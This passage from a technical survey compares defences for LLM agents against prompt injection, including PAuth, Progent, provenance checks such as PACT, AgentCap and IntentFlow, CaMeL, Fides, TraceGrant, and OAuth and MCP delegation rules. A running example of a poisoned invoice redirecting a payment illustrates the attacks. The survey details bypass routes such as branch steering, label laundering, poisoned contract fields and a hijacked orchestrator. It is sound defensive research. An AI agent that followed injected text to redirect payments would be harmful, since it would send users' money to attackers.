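Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them based on AgentDojo. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth "blocked" all 634, meaning that it opened a dialog with the user, who could still approve the call. None of these calls came from prompt injection. An exact comparison will catch a changed account number if the slice is correct, so the result mainly confirms that the slices were correct.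 Two of the researchers also inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors.

Of 100 legitimate tasks in their original wording, 71 went through without a dialog. After the researchers added every missing detail to the other 29, all 100 did. Writing the slices cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model. The larger obstacle is that banks and registers would have to run language models and accept signed tasks, and users would have to let every service involved read the whole request.

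### What the user's words leave open

Surapani and colleagues criticise policies written by language models as circular, and name PAuth as an example. The criticism doesn't fit PAuth well, because each service uses its own model to write the slice, and that model has no access to outside data. In Progent's main tests, GPT-4o did act as both agent and policy writer, but it wrote the first policy from the query and the tool descriptions alone. A policy written this way is finished before the agent opens the invoice, so the line about A-9902 can't affect it.

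That answer covers only the first policy. Progent's later policy revisions take tool results into account, and ToolFence's prompt for reviewing a call can include up to 400 characters from the source of each argument. An attacker who wrote that source can use this text to try to influence the review.

The first policy can also be only as specific as the request, as four ways of asking for the same payment show.

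| The employee's request | What the words settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay 1,840 euros to A-7731" | Account and amount | Nothing that affects the payment |
| "Pay V-104's invoice of 1,840 euros" | Supplier and amount | The account, which the register can supply |
| "Pay the attached invoice" | Which document to read | Supplier, account and amount |
| "Sort out the bills from the trade fair" | Roughly which bills | Almost everything else |

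Users often leave details out of their requests. The only tasks in PAuth's test that needed a dialog were 29 of the 95 based on AgentDojo (about 31%), whose requests lacked a detail or pointed to another source for it. One asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" without naming them. Real requests are probably vaguer, because benchmark tasks must be specific enough to grade.

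**The request refers to a document.** Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy can permit only a search for that email. The list turns out to include summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack. These steps need tools outside the policy, so Progent has to request approval. The user has in effect let the sender of the email choose the task. If someone else has got into Alice's account, the user's request provides no way to tell a false list from the real one.

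"Pay the attached invoice" likewise leaves the payment details to whoever wrote the invoice. Under ToolFence's instructions to its reviewing model, a request to pay a named bill authorises paying the recipient and amount stated in it. That works if the attacker's text is in some other file, as in the case *ToolFence* describes. In V-104's case, the line about A-9902 is in the invoice itself, so the payment would go through. PAuth would instead stop and ask whether to pay A-9902, and the employee would need to know, or look up, that V-104 uses A-7731. The operator therefore has to establish in advance that the register takes precedence over the invoice, because the employee's request doesn't specify this.

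**The request may be vague.** A policy writer that can't tell which bills the employee means has to guess, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task may lead to a policy wider than necessary. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the user a readable version of the scope before work starts, or keeping approved templates for common tasks. A template for paying bills could always take accounts from the register and amounts from purchase orders, however the request was worded. Templates would be of little use for tasks nobody had anticipated.

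**The model misreads a clear request.** Sharma and colleagues argue that such mistakes mostly cause unnecessary dialogs. If the model writes the wrong account number into a slice, the legitimate payment fails, and an attacker's payment succeeds only if the wrong number is the attacker's. This argument is convincing for wrong values but not for missing conditions. If the employee writes "pay V-104 if the goods have arrived" and the model leaves out the condition, the payment passes even if the goods have not arrived, because the account and amount are correct. Progent's rules can also contain wildcards, so a carelessly written rule could allow any value for `to_account`.

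*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) examines policies that models wrote for whole catalogues of tools. The frontier models made only one error, but it left one of the catalogues vulnerable. The paper recommends treating a generated policy as untrusted input and testing it before enforcement begins. For a payment rule, a simple test could be to try the right amount with an account number that belongs to nobody, and reject the rule if it allows the call.

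### A compromised model and a harmful effect

The benchmark results above combine two questions: whether the model asked for something outside the task, and whether the call then took effect. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates them. For a request $q$ during a task with scope $T$, he defines

$$C = \mathbb{1}[q \notin T], \qquad H = C \cdot \mathbb{1}[q \text{ was executed}].$$

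$C$ records that the model was compromised, and $H$ that harm followed. A permission check can change $H$ but not $C$.

Running the agent separately with each credential makes the credentials hard to compare, because a language model can give different answers on different runs. The agent may try to delete a file with one credential and only read a file with another. The second credential then looks safer, even though the agent never tried to delete anything with it. In Hagverdiyev's paired replay, the model reads the attacker's text and chooses its next call once. The software saves that call and submits it under each credential in turn, restoring the simulated service to the same state before each submission. Any difference in the outcome must then come from the credential and its checks.

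He wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and ran each ten times with five small models on a local computer. He compared four credentials. One had no limits on actions or resources. The other three permitted only the actions and resources that the task required: a plain token, one that also required proof that the sender held a particular key, and one that relied on a separate policy program.

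| Model | Valid decisions after reading the attack | Calls outside the task | Executed with the broad credential | Executed with any scoped credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

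The models chose 2,054 calls outside the task, and 1,649 of them took effect under the broad credential. The other 405 failed for different reasons, so they should not be counted as calls stopped by a scoped credential. The table also shows why it helps to separate choosing a call outside the task from that call taking effect. Gemma 3 went outside the task more often than Llama 3.1, but fewer of its calls took effect, so counting only harmful effects would make Gemma seem harder to mislead.

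The scoped credentials blocked none of the 2,463 permitted calls that the models made after reading an attack. After a blocked call, the model got one more turn. It then did something permitted or stopped using tools in 54% to 100% of cases, depending mainly on the model. Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the model's final answer to the user was correct.

The zeros are unsurprising, as he says. A service that enforces a list of permitted actions and resources will refuse a call that isn't on it. Pairing did not make the estimates more precise, because the scoped result never varied. If $X$ is the result with the broad credential and $Y$ the result with a scoped one, then $Y = 0$ gives $\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X)$, whether or not both come from the same call. Pairing still ensures that the credentials are compared on the same calls.

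More importantly for policies derived from requests, Hagverdiyev supplied the correct scope for every scenario himself. His experiment shows how much harm a correct $\hat{T}(u)$ can prevent when the model has already gone wrong, but not how often a policy writer will produce one. A smaller trial on six AgentDojo tasks has the same limitation. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad credential and in none of 24 with a scoped one, but the agent completed the user's task in only 5 of the broad-credential runs and 6 of the scoped runs.

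Scopes of this kind list actions and resources, so they don't prevent misuse that involves only the listed actions and resources. In an earlier pilot, the scope allowed an agent to make the same legitimate payment twice. A limit of one use, as in ToolFence, would have prevented the second payment.

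## Checking where each argument came from

A request such as "Pay V-104's invoice of 1,840 euros" doesn't include the account number, so the agent has to find it elsewhere. It might take A-7731 from the supplier register or A-9902 from the invoice. The string the model writes into `to_account` doesn't show which source it came from, but software around the model can record the source. This record is the value's provenance, and a provenance check compares it with the sources the operator accepts for that argument.

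### Labels that follow the data

The operator first labels the sources, for example marking the employee's request and the register as trusted and the invoice as untrusted. One record may need both labels. In a list of bank transactions, the bank supplies the amounts and dates, but whoever sent the money wrote the description. The software then keeps the labels attached as the agent copies, combines or summarises values, and checks the labels before a tool runs.

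Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, present a monitor of this kind called PACT. Let $O(v)$ be the set of sources that contributed to a value $v$. If the agent's software makes $w$ out of $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, then

$$O(w) = O(v_1) \cup \cdots \cup O(v_n).$$

In simplified form, PACT allows a call only if every argument $v_i$ satisfies

$$O(v_i) \subseteq S_i,$$

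where $S_i$ is the set of sources that may determine that argument. For `to_account`, $S_i$ might contain the request and the register. For the payment reference it could also contain the invoice. The agent can then copy V-104's invoice number into the payment but not the account number printed beside it. In a controlled test, applying one standard to all arguments instead of separate ones cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 40%.

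Labels also have to stay attached to a value as it moves between steps. Suppose the agent copies A-9902 into a notes file and reads the file back an hour later. If the software treats the notes as the agent's own work, it loses the link between the number and the invoice, which security researchers call laundering. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking sources from one step to the next, legitimate work was unaffected but PACT's security score fell from 100% to 80%. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle to summaries, so a model's summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted even though the model wrote it.

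When a model has read several sources, it is hard in practice to tell which one it used for an argument. PACT looks for exact matches, then applies rules of thumb, and uses a language model for the arguments that remain. On 20 real tools, this procedure gave the right provenance 77.4% of the time. When the source is unclear, it chooses the less trusted label, so some errors only cause needless refusals. But Fan and colleagues also found that it gives tool outputs too much trust, which is how an attacker's value gets through.

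### Account numbers that occur only in the invoice

Suppose the caterer from the trade fair has account A-3056, and the agent has looked up both V-104 and V-233 in the register. A provenance check on `to_account` then gives these results.

| Account | Whose it is | Where the agent found it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-7731 | V-104 | Register | Allowed |
| A-9902 | The attacker | Invoice only | Refused |
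| A-3056 | The caterer | Invoice only | Refused |
| A-4420 | V-233 | Register | Allowed |

The check refuses A-9902 without having to detect that the line in V-104's invoice is an attack. Rewording that line doesn't help the attacker, because the label doesn't depend on the wording.

The caterer is the hard case because it is a genuine supplier and the company owes it money, but its account number has the same provenance as A-9902. Any rule based only on provenance must treat the two alike. Labelling the caterer's invoice as trusted would allow the payment, but it would also allow payment to any account number a forger had put on the invoice. To tell the two apart, the company needs information from outside the document, such as a signed contract or an employee's approval of the new payee.

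The last row shows the opposite error, where the check allows a payment it should block. If the employee asked to pay V-104, the agent should not pay V-233, but A-4420 passes because it comes from the register. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". In their example, a user wants to email a manager and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. They wrote 50 cases of this type, and a check on provenance alone allowed all 50. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 and carried out all 50 legitimate tasks in the same set.

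The researchers gave IntentFlow the correct interpretation of each request, so the test shows that provenance alone leaves a gap but doesn't measure how reliably a deployed system would close it. On a larger set of 200 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 50.5% with provenance alone to 12.0% with IntentFlow. The attacks that still succeeded all changed content, such as an email's subject, but not its destination.

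Comparing values with the request can also go wrong. IntentFlow's prototype treats any fragment of the request as user-supplied. If a payment tool applied that rule to amounts, and the user asked to pay 1,840 euros, a payment of 840 euros would also pass the check.

### AgentCap's tokens

*AgentCap* combines a provenance check with tokens that each permit one narrow kind of action. A wrapper receives the model's tool call and asks a policy engine for a token. If the engine issues one, a gateway checks it before passing the call to the tool. A policy for the payment tool, adapted from the one that *AgentCap* gives for a bank, might be:

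```text
grant make_payment {
  resource: "company_account/payments"
  action: write
  intent: [pay_bill, pay_deposit]
  budget: 1
  ttl: 30s
  requires: [get_balance]
  trust: >= 0.8
  bound_params: [to_account]
}
```

The last line marks `to_account` as a protected argument. Elsewhere in the policy, the operator marks the user's task and selected fields from the company's applications as trusted, and free text from retrieved documents as untrusted. During the task, AgentCap records the values each source supplies. It refuses a protected argument if only untrusted sources have supplied its value.

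This differs slightly from the rule in PACT, which requires every source that contributed to a value to be acceptable. AgentCap checks whether the value also occurs somewhere trusted. If V-104's invoice and the register both contain A-7731, AgentCap allows the payment, whichever copy the model read. This makes the rule easier to apply to an ordinary agent, whose reasoning nobody can trace. But once the agent has looked up V-233, the rule also accepts A-4420 for any payment.

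Provenance is one of seven conditions for issuing a token. The tool must also be in the policy's catalogue, the declared intent must be on the list, and the agent must already hold valid tokens for any prerequisite, in this case a balance check. The new token must not form a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds. The agent must have a high enough trust score and must not be in a sandbox.

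If all seven hold, the engine signs a token for this agent, session, action and resource. In the example, the token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. The gateway checks the signature, expiry time and remaining uses, and whether the agent, action and resource match. The token doesn't include the account number or amount, so the gateway relies on the wrapper to pass on the same arguments the engine checked.

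The model supplies the declared intent, so the line in the invoice can make the model write `pay_bill` as easily as A-9902. The check can still refuse a tool for a purpose the operator never allowed, and it ties each token to one stated purpose. Because AgentCap requires all seven conditions to hold, a suitable intent cannot make up for a failed provenance check.

The trust score could let an attacker who can't steal the money stop the company from paying its bills. An agent starts at 0.8. Each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. If an operator combined these default settings with the policy above, one refused payment to A-9902 would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes in a row before it could pay anyone.

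### What AgentCap stopped

The researchers tested AgentCap on all 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo and on the 1,054 attacked cases in InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Change in tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | −3.1 points |
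| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 65.37% | −5.9 points |

The reductions in attack success are too large to be due to chance. The harm to legitimate work is much less certain, because the researchers ran each condition only once. AgentDojo has 97 tasks without attacks, so the drops of 3.1 and 7.2 points amount to three and seven tasks, and ordinary variation between runs could produce part of those drops.

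With GPT-4o, three kinds of attack still succeeded. Some aimed only to make the agent write a particular answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The policy above has this gap because it protects the account but not the amount, so an invoice could still cause the agent to send 4,900 euros to V-104. In the third kind, the attacker's value came from a field that nobody had labelled untrusted.

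All of this depends on the policies, which the researchers wrote from the benchmark's tool schemas and task descriptions and left unchanged during the tests. The policies contain no rules against particular attack texts, but the researchers knew which tasks the agent would have to do, and a company writing a policy for next year's work would not.

The same point affects the comparison with Progent, because a model wrote Progent's rules for each task in this test. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent completed 68.04% of AgentDojo's tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AgentCap. Under attack, it completed 59.64% and 74.88%. Fewer attacks also succeeded with AgentCap. Progent's rules often blocked values that the model had not anticipated, whereas AgentCap accepts any protected value with a trusted source. That is a plausible advantage of provenance checks, but people familiar with the tasks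 wrote AgentCap's policies, so the test can't establish how much of the difference comes from the mechanism.

### CaMeL's two models

Searching for matching strings after the model has read everything is guesswork in some cases. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the guesswork by keeping the planning model away from untrusted text altogether. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on it, describes how it works. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A second model reads untrusted documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the second model when the plan needs something from a document, and carries out the tool calls. For the invoice, a careless plan might be:

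```python
invoice = read_file("v104.pdf")
account = ask_second_model("Which account?", invoice)
make_payment(account, 1840)
```

Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023. By itself, it keeps the invoice from adding a tool call to the plan, but the second model can still return A-9902, the account number in the invoice. CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and who may read it. When the plan reaches `make_payment`, the interpreter finds that `account` came from the invoice, and the operator's policy can refuse the call. If the plan instead looks up V-104 in the register, the number in the invoice is not passed to `make_payment`.

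A policy can use the record of permitted readers to prevent leaks. If a value comes from a confidential file, the policy can refuse to email it to anyone without permission to read that file, even if the address is trustworthy.

### Fides and its variables

A complete plan is difficult to write when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Fides, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model plan one step at a time. But once the model reads an untrusted document, everything it writes afterwards must be treated as untrusted, because nobody can tell what the document influenced. Fides therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The model can write a call that sends `#read_emails_0` to a colleague without seeing the emails, and Fides inserts their text just before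 the call runs.

If the planner needs to know something about the contents, it can have an isolated second model read them, with the reply limited to a fixed format, as in L3M's example of sorting bug reports. The operator may then let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer, even though that answer comes from untrusted text.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general form of the policies. Let $\ell$ be the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call, and $\ell_i$ the label of argument $i$. The call may go ahead if

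$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ are the least trusted labels that the policy accepts. The first condition covers something that AgentCap's check on arguments doesn't: whether untrusted text influenced the decision to pay at all. The second allows a different standard for each argument. Fan and colleagues criticise CaMeL and Fides for judging a call only as a whole, but Costa and colleagues explicitly describe requiring a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

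Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks turned off, and none against Fides with the checks on. An ordinary agent with the same checks but no variables also stopped every attack. The variables helped the agent get more work done under the checks, except on the travel tasks.

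| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The banking figure reflects the same problem as the caterer example. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a bill or a notice and follow its instructions. Reading the document makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment, as its designers intended. The researchers got the zero after marking as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. An operator has to label fields without knowing where an attacker will write, so the zero may not hold in practice.

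Correct labels also don't make the agent's reasoning sound. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transaction descriptions in variables, and GPT-4o did not look at them. It treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password, which broke no rule because the amounts were trusted.

### What later work found

**Influence without copying.** *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL's tracking can miss cases in which untrusted data determines a value without supplying it. Suppose the employee's request contains both suppliers' accounts, and the plan includes these lines:

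```python
account = "A-4420"
if bill_is_from_V104:        # the answer comes from the invoice
    account = "A-7731"
```

If the invoice leads the second model to answer "no", the interpreter skips the last line. `account` keeps its trusted label and its first value, although the invoice's contents determined who gets paid. An attacker can't introduce A-9902 this way, but can choose between accounts already in the plan. Even with perfect labels, untrusted data can switch a plan from one branch to another, which the paper calls branch steering. The paper also cites a finding that CaMeL leaks information when it retries a plan after a refusal, because the pattern of failures depends on the data.

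**Plans that hand over control.** *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports an extreme case from reruns of CaMeL. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop with an instruction for every tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded through this loop with policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the reruns but completed far fewer tasks.

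*The LLMbda Calculus* also notes that four independently developed systems, including CaMeL and Fides, have trouble with payments whose details come from a document. CaMeL's designers place such tasks outside their threat model. The paper takes the shared difficulty as a limit of the whole approach, and the comparison of A-9902 with A-3056 supports that reading.

Estimates of how much this checking reduces task completion vary so much that no single figure deserves much weight. Fan and colleagues found that agents completed 11.3% to 30.9% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 18.6% to 46.4% with PACT, depending on the model. Another team ran CaMeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and got 75.3%. Such tests differ in the model, the policies and the code that connects CaMeL to the benchmark.

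*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Fides to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reported added token use of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for Fides. Fides calls the planning model again at every step with the full history, while CaMeL calls it once.

### Admitting evidence at run time

The second team was Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*. Their own system fixes in advance which evidence may fill each gap in the request, and then lets the agent go and find it. Before the agent reads anything, a model turns the request and the tool schemas into a contract, and ordinary code checks that the contract is consistent. For the invoice it might contain, in simplified form:

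```text
may     make one payment
must    look up V-104 in the register, then pay
bind    to_account: the account field of that lookup
        amount_eur: 1840, from the request
verify  the bank reports a payment with these values
```

This resembles the empty slot in Agenra's policies, except that a model writes new rules for each request. When the register returns A-7731, TraceGrant admits it as evidence only if the lookup is the step now due and the tool, the query and the type of field all match the contract. A lookup of V-233 is a different query, so TraceGrant doesn't admit A-4420. If a search returns several records, a rule set in advance must pick one, not the model.

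The line about A-9902 remains in the model's context and may still lead the model to propose the wrong payment. If it does, TraceGrant refuses the call and reports which evidence is missing, so the agent can do the lookup and try again. For an approved call, TraceGrant issues a single-use certificate that, unlike AgentCap's token, contains the exact arguments. It then checks the bank's response before marking the step as done.

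With TraceGrant, no attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo cases or 400 Agent Security Bench cases, each run three times. The agent completed 80.71% of AgentDojo's tasks when not attacked, compared with 85.28% without TraceGrant, and took 30.2 seconds per task instead of 22.9.

Neither benchmark on which TraceGrant stopped every attack tested it severely. On AgentDojo, only 9.64% of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash without any defence, and removing TraceGrant's run-time checks raised the rate from zero to only 0.76%. On the other benchmark, 85% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, but those attacks work by adding a malicious tool, and TraceGrant had recorded the list of permitted tools before the attack tools appeared. In a separate test that is more informative about the checks, the researchers directly submitted 82 calls with a wrong source, too wide a scope, the wrong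 order or a repeated effect. TraceGrant refused all of them, and without the run-time checks 88.6% went through.

They then wrote 100 attacks with full knowledge of the system, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, where the attacker had put their own account number and an amount of 250. The contract named the file as the source of the payment details, so TraceGrant accepted both values, issued a certificate and confirmed that the bank had carried out the payment correctly. In another of their cases, an invoice contained genuine payment details and an instruction to send money elsewhere, and TraceGrant refused the second account. The outcome depends on whether the attacker can alter the field that the contract relies on or only add text near it.

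The other successful attack used a landlord's notice about a change in rent. The contract specified where the new amount had to come from but omitted the recipient, which is an optional argument of the tool. The agent redirected the rent to the attacker. The researchers had earlier compared 97 contracts with human-written references and found none too permissive, so the references apparently had the same gap.

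Liao and colleagues suggest authenticating individual fields, comparing several sources, or asking the user to confirm critical changes. For V-104, the contract only needs to take the account from the register. The caterer has no entry there, so the contract must either accept the number on the invoice, as it did with the poisoned bill, or hold the payment until somebody approves the new account.

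## Carrying limits through credentials and sub-agents

The company's enforcement point can hold the caterer's payment until somebody approves the account. The bank has no part in that check, though, and acts on any payment request that comes with the company's credential. Earlier, the attacker's options were $(K \cap P) \setminus T$, the calls that the credentials and the operator's rules both permit but the task doesn't need. The operator's rules limit only the calls that pass through the check. For a call that goes around it, the options grow to

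$$K \setminus T,$$

and if the credential can pay anyone, A-9902 is among them.

An agent that can run commands might find the credential in a file and contact the bank directly, or a developer might connect a second tool to the same credential and forget to add the check. DIF's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), a draft survey of delegation standards from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, also warns that tokens tend to appear in logs and in the text agents read. Anyone who obtains a bearer token can use it. The company can shrink $K$ itself by giving the agent a credential that the bank accepts only for certain payments. The bank then refuses A-9902 however the request arrives.

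### What four OAuth standards add

OAuth separates the authorisation server, which issues tokens, from the service that holds the resource, here the bank. The agent's software asks the authorisation server for a token, the user or an administrator consents, and the bank checks the token on every request. Scopes and three later additions to OAuth limit or pass on access in different ways.

| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open for V-104's invoice |
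|---|---|---|
| Scopes | The kind of access, such as `payments.write` | The account, the amount and the purpose |
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707) | Which service may accept the token | Every payment at that service |
| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | The details of a transaction, such as its account and amount | Whether those details are right |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | How to get a further token for another service or agent on the user's behalf | How narrow the new token has to be |

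Resource indicators stop someone from using a token for the company's calendar at the bank. Rich authorization requests are the only one of the four that can limit the account itself. The payment software might ask for a token with these details:

```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "to_account": "A-7731",
  "max_amount_eur": 1840
}
```

If the bank supports this type of request, it can refuse A-9902 even when the company's own check has failed. But some component has to fill in the account number, and if the model does so after reading the invoice, the bank may enforce a limit that allows only A-9902. Surapani and colleagues identify the same unsolved problem. Token formats can already carry such details, but there is no settled way to turn a task in ordinary language into limits that a service can enforce.

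With token exchange, a component presents a token it holds to the authorisation server and asks for a new one. Sources disagree on whether this preserves a record of who delegated to whom. *Delegation Without Trust* says the standard records the chain, while Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that the new token carries no record of the original. According to DIF, the authorisation server can record every exchange it handles, but the agents that receive the tokens can't see that record. An operator who wants the bank to see the chain should therefore check what its authorisation server puts in the tokens.

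### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol bases its authorisation rules on OAuth. Its revision of 28 July 2026 is the specification's fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026) still counted five stages in mid-November. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July changes as refinements that introduce no fundamentally new authorisation concepts.

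The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A tool server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment. If a server that clients reach over the web supports authorisation, clients must use resource indicators to name it when they request a token. The server must refuse any token issued for a different service, and must not forward such tokens because, according to the protocol's security guidance, doing so can create a confused deputy. However, resource indicators bind a token to its destination only if the authorisation server supports them.

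In the invoice case, the agent's token only gives it access to the payment tool's server, which needs a separate credential for the bank. Even if the agent's token is narrow, the server's credential may allow payments to anyone. Whoever runs the server decides how narrow to make that credential.

A server can also refuse a call if the token lacks the necessary scopes, and list the scopes required. It may, but need not, base this list on the call's arguments. For example, a payment server could require `payments.registered` for A-7731 and `payments.any` for A-9902. When the client asks for a new token, it should request these scopes together with those it requested before, to keep the access it needs for other operations. But permissions can then accumulate over a long session. An agent that needed `payments.any` for one approved payment may still have it when it opens the next invoice.

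The specification doesn't define the scopes, who may approve them, or how the authorisation server works internally. It also has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent hands work to another. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for coming releases.

Many servers don't meet even the current standard. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live remote servers, over 40% of which exposed tools without any authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

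### Requiring both the user's and the agent's permission

Many companies run one agent for all their employees, and its credential has to cover what any of them might need. A common safeguard is to allow a call only if the user and the agent each have permission for it. In the notation of *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, published in March 2026, $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access $s_2$. Its confused deputy, the agent that shows salaries to an employee who may not see them, is the case where $(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R$ but $(s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$. The safeguard removes this case by requiring both permissions:

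$$\text{allow} \iff (s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R \;\wedge\; (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

It gives these results, assuming that the employee who handles V-104's invoice may pay any account.

| Attempted access | User permitted? | Agent permitted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk without access to salaries asks an agent that has it | No | Yes | Refused |
| A personnel manager asks the payment agent for salaries | Yes | No | Refused |
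| The agent pays V-104 at A-7731 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Text in the invoice makes the agent pay A-9902 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The rule stops the clerk but not the invoice, because the attacker is borrowing the employee's access as well as the agent's.

The framework paper has its own example of this gap. A user tells a cooking assistant to order the ingredients for dinner, and text on the recipe's website tells it to use the payment card ending in 9876. Both the user and the agent may use that card, but the paper counts this as a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet the purchase is secure under the paper's general definition of a secure action. So that an agent can follow a recipe, the definition accepts instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective, and the paper says that paying with the named card does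 serve it. Judging each argument separately would resolve the conflict, since buying tofu serves the request but nothing in the request selects that card.

Whom the operator counts as the user also matters. In Noma's demonstration on GitHub, a stranger opened the issue and an automation assigned it. A rule that treated the stranger as the user would have prevented the leak, because the stranger had no right to read the private repository, but a rule that used the automation's permissions might not have.

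### How a read-only limit disappears

Large tasks often involve several agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task and hands the parts to sub-agents, which may have tools and credentials of their own. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a limit gets lost on the way:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
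3. The text asks for something more than a summary, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the job to a finance sub-agent without telling it that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential from the sub-agent and makes the payment.
6. The service that carries out the payment can authenticate the sub-agent, but can't tell that an email prompted the payment.

Each agent used only access it had: the orchestrator sent a message to the finance sub-agent, which exists to make payments. Even a rule that requires both the user and the sub-agent to have permission can fail here. If the user may pay suppliers in general, both have permission and the payment goes through. The credential that the payment tool received did not include the task-specific limit that would have prevented the payment.

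Surapani and colleagues attribute such failures partly to how agents communicate. An orchestrator summarises the user's request for a sub-agent, and the summary can omit a restriction. A "read-only" instruction in the message would be no more binding than any other prompt instruction, and a hijacked orchestrator could leave it out.

### AgentCap's rule for passing on a token

Attenuation prevents this by making every token an agent passes on no wider than the one it holds. AgentCap, whose single-action tokens come after a check on each argument's source, has a precise rule for it. Let the parent token permit action $a$ on resource $r$, with budget $b$, lifetime $t$ and remaining delegation depth $d$. A child token must satisfy

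$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad t' \le t, \quad d' < d.$$

Suppose the orchestrator has a token that lets it read the invoice inbox 20 times within ten minutes, with a remaining depth of 2. It could request the following tokens for the finance sub-agent.

| Requested token | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the inbox 5 times in two minutes, depth 1 | Issued |
| Make one payment in 30 seconds, depth 1 | Refused: different action and resource |
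| Read the inbox 50 times in two minutes, depth 1 | Refused: larger budget |
| Read the inbox 5 times in two minutes, depth 2 | Refused: the depth must fall |

The attacker's text can still make the orchestrator ask for the payment, but the orchestrator has no payment token to pass on. This protection requires the sub-agent to act only through delegated tokens. If the sub-agent also keeps a standing credential for the bank, it can still use that to make the payment.

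Because the depth falls at every step, a chain that starts at 2 can have at most two delegations. DIF is sceptical of rules that forbid further delegation, since an agent can always make calls on another agent's behalf or share its key, and a ban only hides this. A depth limit still helps against runaway chains of sub-agents, but it can't stop an agent from relaying calls for another.

The requirement for the same resource also means that an orchestrator with a token for the whole inbox can't use this rule to give a sub-agent access to a single message. For payments, the orchestrator can pass on a token for `company_account/payments`, but that token doesn't contain an account number. The check on where the account number came from must therefore also apply when the sub-agent carries out the task. Otherwise, the sub-agent could use A-9902.

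### A gap analysis of four frameworks

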